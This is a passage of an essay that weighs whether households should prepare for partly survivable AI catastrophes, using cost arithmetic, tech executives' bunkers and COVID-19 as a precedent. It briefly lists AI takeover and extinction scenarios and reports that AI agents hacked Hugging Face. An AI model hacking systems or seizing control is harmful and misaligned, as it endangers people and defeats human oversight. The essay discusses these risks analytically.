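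The chance of extinction does not affect the calculation. A person who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but gives the middle case 1 per cent, has as much reason to buy the kit as an optimist who also gives it 1 per cent. Becoming more pessimistic can even weaken the case for preparing. A person might give extinction and the middle case 30 per cent each, then conclude that most of the disasters they had thought survivable would kill everyone, and revise the figures to 55 and 5 per cent. The retreat's value would then fall from $420,000 to $70,000.

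The result also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A cyberattack that cut off power and water for two weeks might kill 1 person in 10,000. If the kit removed a tenth of that risk and spared its owner hardship they would pay $500 to avoid, it would be worth $640 if the attack happened, or $64 given a 10 per cent chance of an attack. Most of the $70,000 must therefore come from much deadlier catastrophes, and a pandemic is the only example in which a household's purchases plausibly make that much difference.

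### How large the middle case is

Some contributors to LessWrong think few AI outcomes would leave most people dead and some alive. One wrote that in most outcomes either everyone lives or everyone dies, and that the near misses would be strange or oppressive societies. Another pointed out that if an AI started a nuclear war, it would probably still be there afterwards to deal with the survivors. On the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody likewise concludes that no bunker would save a billionaire from a superintelligence determined to kill everyone.

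Others expect a catastrophe that some people would survive. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* treats war, civil unrest and broken supply chains as more likely than an attempt to kill everyone. It argues that an AI that wanted power would only have to control or destroy institutions. A LessWrong commenter argued that even a superintelligence would need time, experiments and computing power to work out a perfect plan, so it might settle for a quicker one that killed most people but left some survivors. The commenter's idea of preparation was a forest hut with no electricity and no minerals underground, which goes well beyond a household emergency kit.

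The two views do better on different scenarios.

| Scenario | Would some people survive? | What a household could usefully do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Almost certainly | Buy respirators and store food |
| Cyberattack on power, water or banks | Nearly everyone would | Store water and cash, and keep offline backups |
| Rogue AI that people contain | Nearly everyone would | The same |
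| War between great powers over AI | Many would, depending on where they live | Little, without somewhere else to go |
| Mass job losses and unrest | Nearly everyone would | Save money and know the neighbours |
| AI that takes control and spares people | Yes, on its terms | Nothing obvious |
| AI that sets out to kill everyone | Probably not | Nothing |

The all-or-nothing view fits the last row and nearly fits the one above it. It fits the others badly, unless a hostile superintelligence soon follows. Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who divide outcomes in two are mostly describing where the world ends up, whereas Norman is describing what could happen on the way, and notes that even a good outcome could follow a difficult transition. A pandemic in 2029 could be followed by either universal prosperity or extinction in 2040. A mask would be worth having in 2029 in either case,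 since even if extinction followed, it could give its owner up to eleven more years of life.

Events in 2026 give the messier view some support. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted in September 2026, industry leaders call recent cyberattacks a sign of what is to come. These incidents show that AI can do harm well short of extinction. But they were far too small to count as catastrophes, so they provide little evidence of how often a middle-sized harm would grow into one that kills 5 per cent of people.

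Nobody has data from which to estimate that chance, and a reasonable person could put it anywhere from a fraction of 1 per cent to 20 or 30 per cent. On these figures, the kit is worth having unless someone's estimate is near the bottom of that range, but whether the retreat is worth having depends entirely on the estimate.

### Whether it can wait

In the comments on *Preparing for the apocalypse*, one reader objected that preparing now would help only if civilisation collapsed with little warning and people could still survive it. The reader thought the chance of this was negligible, and expected plenty of time to prepare if AI progressed slowly and stopped at the collapse of civilisation.

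The objection is right that buying early is only worthwhile if the middle case is sudden. If nine out of ten such catastrophes gave people enough warning to shop, the value of a kit at a 10 per cent chance would fall from $7,000 to $700. But the objection is about how much warning the world would have, and a household has only until everyone else goes shopping. In 2020, governments had at least a month of warning, while shoppers in Oregon had about four days between official advice and empty shelves. A cyberattack gives no warning. Job losses give the most, and people can build up savings gradually.

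Waiting to act until AI becomes dangerous also requires agreement on when that has happened. People who planned to act when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, may already have missed it. According to the article in To Vima, OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that its latest model represented AGI. Most people carried on as before, which has so far been the right decision.

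### Cheap measures that work anyway

Norman's advice is to choose preparations that are cheap, useful in many situations and do not require anyone to guess what will happen. That gives three recommendations:

- a reusable respirator for £20 to £40, with spare filters and some practice in checking that it seals, which works best on a clean-shaven face
- unique passwords, two-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups, plus an agreement with family never to send money after an urgent message without checking by another route
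- enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks, or a month or two for people with plenty of space and money

Norman suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on all this, then stopping.

AI strengthens the case for the security advice more directly than the case for storing tinned food. Criminals already use stolen passwords, and AI makes it easier to imitate a relative's voice. Agreeing to check suspicious requests with a phone call costs nothing and could stop a fraud. John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) also suggests copying family photographs and unfinished novels to offline drives, in case an attack destroys what is stored online.

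The weakness of advice like this is that the same reasoning would justify a fire blanket, a first-aid course, a second torch and many other cheap things that are useful in many situations. Norman's limit of a week addresses that better than any ranking would. At $20 an hour, the week is also the largest cost on the list, at $800, about twice the price of the equipment. Someone short of time should therefore buy the mask, change the passwords and skip the rest.

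### Preparing as a signal

*Preparing for the apocalypse* reports that people tend not to take its author's warning that AI could bring disaster within 20 years seriously, partly because the author does not live as though it were true. Learning to survive without electricity or shops would be useful and would also be an honest signal of belief.

Preparations show that someone sincerely believes in an AI catastrophe only if a person without that belief would be unwilling to make them. A $30 mask doesn't show this because it is cheap. Neither does a bunker, because people buy bunkers for many other reasons, including enjoyment, and survivalists have stocked them since the 1960s for disasters unrelated to AI. A bunker may also send the wrong message, since its builder appears to believe that a shelter would help and that their own family will be inside it.

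Giving something up is more convincing evidence that someone fears an AI catastrophe than building a shelter. "Henry", the Californian researcher with the home shelter, has also sworn off dating to concentrate on his work and gives a third of his income to AI safety organisations, according to Huxiu. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly confirmed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The resignation and Hubinger's statement drew far more attention than one engineer's tent.

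*Preparing for the apocalypse* also raises the opposite worry. Preppers have a reputation for conspiracy theories, and people who warn about AI already sound odd, so prepping could make them seem odder. News coverage partly supports this worry, particularly for the rich. A Chinese article published in October, 虎嗅网's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), sets reports of executives' shelters beside an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said society must tolerate some hacking, fraud and misuse in return for AI's benefits. The article accuses AI's builders of asking the public to accept risks from which they are protecting themselves. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, which she thinks distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

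Both effects are guesses, because neither the post nor its critics measured whether anyone changed their mind. The issue hardly applies to an ordinary household, because outsiders cannot see its supplies.

### Preparing and preventing

Norman's final advice is to go back to helping prevent disaster. In *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017), Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, is harsher and calls prepping "a moral miscalculation". He asks people who fear a revolt of the poor how much they have given to their local homeless shelter.

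Prevention is a very bad purchase for someone who cares only about their own safety. If $1 billion spent on AI safety cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, a $400 donation would reduce the donor's own risk of death by 4 in a billion, which is worth about six cents to them. If the middle case has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the kit has a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving its owner, which is worth $700. But the donation lowers the risk for all 8.2 billion people alive, and would save about 33 of them on average. Even if safety spending were a thousand times less effective, it would still save far more lives per dollar than the kit.

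People who care a good deal about strangers should therefore put most of their effort into prevention. A mask is still worth buying, because spending a few hundred pounds takes little away from prevention, but a $63,000 shelter or a year spent learning to farm takes away much more. The conflict is smaller for people with no obvious way to help. A nurse or a bus driver can vote, write to a politician and donate, and still have a week free to prepare.

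### Bunkers and stores

Altman's stores are the most famous in the industry. In 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land at Big Sur on the Californian coast. SFist (2016) quotes him explaining that his friends talk about the end of the world when drunk, and that their favourite scenarios were a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. He told Business Insider that he kept the supplies "for fun", did not expect to use them, and loved Big Sur anyway. Business Insider reported that when he was asked in 2023 whether he had a bunker because of AI, he said he had "structures" and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong".

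*Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) presents those stores as something their owner could turn to in an AI-inflicted armageddon, but his own words suggest otherwise. AI was one of his three fears, and he regards the supplies as useless against the AI he is building.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told new researchers in 2023 that the company would definitely build a bunker before it released AGI, and that going inside would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes this from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned a bunker, according to the extract on Slashdot. He said the scientists would need protection because governments would badly want the technology. This is a middle-case worry about people fighting over AI, though reporters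 have often treated it as fear of AI itself. Hao's sources describe only talk of a bunker, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024.

Reports about Anthropic also vary. 虎嗅网 reports that early employees considered buying remote land so they could leave quickly if AI went wrong. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), summarising the same Wall Street Journal article, says the discussions took place in the company's early days and did not lead to a purchase.

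Rich people's spending is weak evidence of what they believe, because the sums are so small relative to their wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is building what he calls a little shelter, of about 465 square metres, under his ranch in Hawaii. 虎嗅网 puts the cost of the whole project, including land, at more than $270 million. For someone with $200 billion, that is the same share of wealth as $135 for a household with $100,000. Reid Hoffman, an investor, estimated in 2017 that more than half of the Silicon Valley billionaires he knew had made some arrangement of this kind, but that was well before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main reason for most of them.

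The blogger Sean Goedecke explains why someone who sincerely fears AI might keep building it. If someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway, and the first to do so can stop everyone else, a person who fears it may feel obliged to build it first. Working at an AI laboratory, like owning a bunker, is therefore a poor guide to what someone believes about the danger.

### Researchers who stop saving

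Several AI researchers have stopped saving for retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told Business Insider that he has less money each year, according to Huxiu. Another interviewee found it hard to imagine leaving money untouched in an account until they were 60, when the world would be so different.

The argument about saving in *Rational retirement plans* resembles the argument about preparing. If superintelligence kills everyone, savings are no use, and if it makes everyone rich, they are hardly needed. Levin partly agrees, and advises people to take the trip to Italy now but not to max out their credit cards.

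In the middle case, by contrast, a household would want all its savings, whether it faced a long slump, a disrupted economy, or a world where AI turned out to matter no more than the internet did. Readers of Levin's post raised this objection, expecting work to lose its value and owners of capital to do better than everyone else. Levin endorsed keeping an emergency fund but doubted that most people had time to save enough to live on.

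Spending down savings and building a shelter reflect opposite beliefs about how likely a survivable catastrophe is. People who spend their pensions must think that both ordinary life and a partly survivable catastrophe are unlikely, whereas Henry, with his three years of food, must think a survivable one is reasonably likely. Both groups expect the future to be very different, and journalists seek out such people, so the interviews don't show how common either choice is. Plenty of others who expect rapid change still book holidays a year ahead and pay into a pension, because they think their choices matter most if AI falls short of expectations.

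*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests scaling retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI will not arrive in time. Someone who thinks that probability is 40 per cent would save 40 per cent of the normal amount. This probably cuts saving too far. At that probability, a person who would normally split a lifetime's income equally between working years and old age, and who finds every halving of their spending equally bad, would do best to save 29 per cent of income. The rule gives only 20 per cent, which is too low because being poor in old age would be worse than spending somewhat less while working.

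In *AI*, a post of advice for worried readers, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the situation with the Cold War, when people faced a small but real risk of sudden death and were right to go on living normally. He also observes that believers in an imminent Judgment Day often made decisions that were poor even given their own beliefs. The comparison suits decisions about pensions and careers, but it applies less to owning a mask, which doesn't disrupt anyone's life.

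### COVID-19 as a precedent

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, asked what the COVID-19 pandemic implied for a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over several years before change becomes explosive. Many researchers think a slow takeoff would be safer, because governments could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious.

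Krakovna argued that governments mostly wasted their advantages in responding to COVID-19. They had dealt with SARS, but did not apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment while the virus spread in China, but most did not. As late as March 2020, commentators were still comparing the virus to flu. Anyone who acted before a consensus formed risked looking hysterical, and she expected the same with AI.

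Another safety researcher agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor, but doubted that the same failures would recur with AI. Institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a problem that builds up over years. Engineers can also study misalignment in weak systems and fix it before they build strong ones, whereas nobody could study COVID-19 before it existed. Others replied that novelty did not cause most of the failures in 2020, since officials waited weeks to impose lockdowns even though the arithmetic of acting early was simple.

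The replies are more convincing about competence and the objection about time, at least if progress stays gradual. Krakovna later saw some reason for hope because governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Practice seems to help with problems that closely resemble the last one, but it is unclear how closely a dangerous AI would resemble the incidents before it.

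Public attention to AI has since risen and fallen much as it does with disease. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in development, but by March 2026 the subject had largely dropped out of conversation, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). It came back in September with Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hack. The work on amnesia and availability would predict this drop in attention and the jump after a vivid event. Attention is a poor guide to the danger here, since models improved throughout.

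The analogy with pandemics fails when it comes to warnings. In February 2020 anyone could count cases, see them doubling and estimate a death rate. Fortune (2026) quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accusing Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence. Her complaint is fair for that post, but it would be unfair to hold all warnings about AI takeover to a similar standard, because no count of past takeovers could exist. Without such evidence, the public has more difficulty telling a good warning from a bad one. Early warnings about the virus also came mostly from people with nothing to sell, while many of the loudest warnings about AI come from people whose employers sell it, which listeners can take as proof of sincerity or as advertising.

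The incentives differ too. No company earned money from the coronavirus spreading, but stopping AI would mean giving up products that people like. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if it could not make it safe, but later made that promise depend on what its competitors do. Scott Alexander argued in 2020 that a modest chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act. That rule is much easier to apply to a household buying a mask than to a government halting an industry, though a catastrophe that kills everyone would also justify far greater sacrifices than COVID-19 did.

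People learned from COVID-19 because nearly all of them survived it. Shoppers who couldn't get masks in January 2020 could buy them by the summer, and governments that handled the first wave badly could do better in the second. A partly survivable AI catastrophe might allow similar corrections. In the worst case there would be no second chance, which is why Norman tells readers to spend a week on their own supplies and the rest of their time on the risk to everyone.
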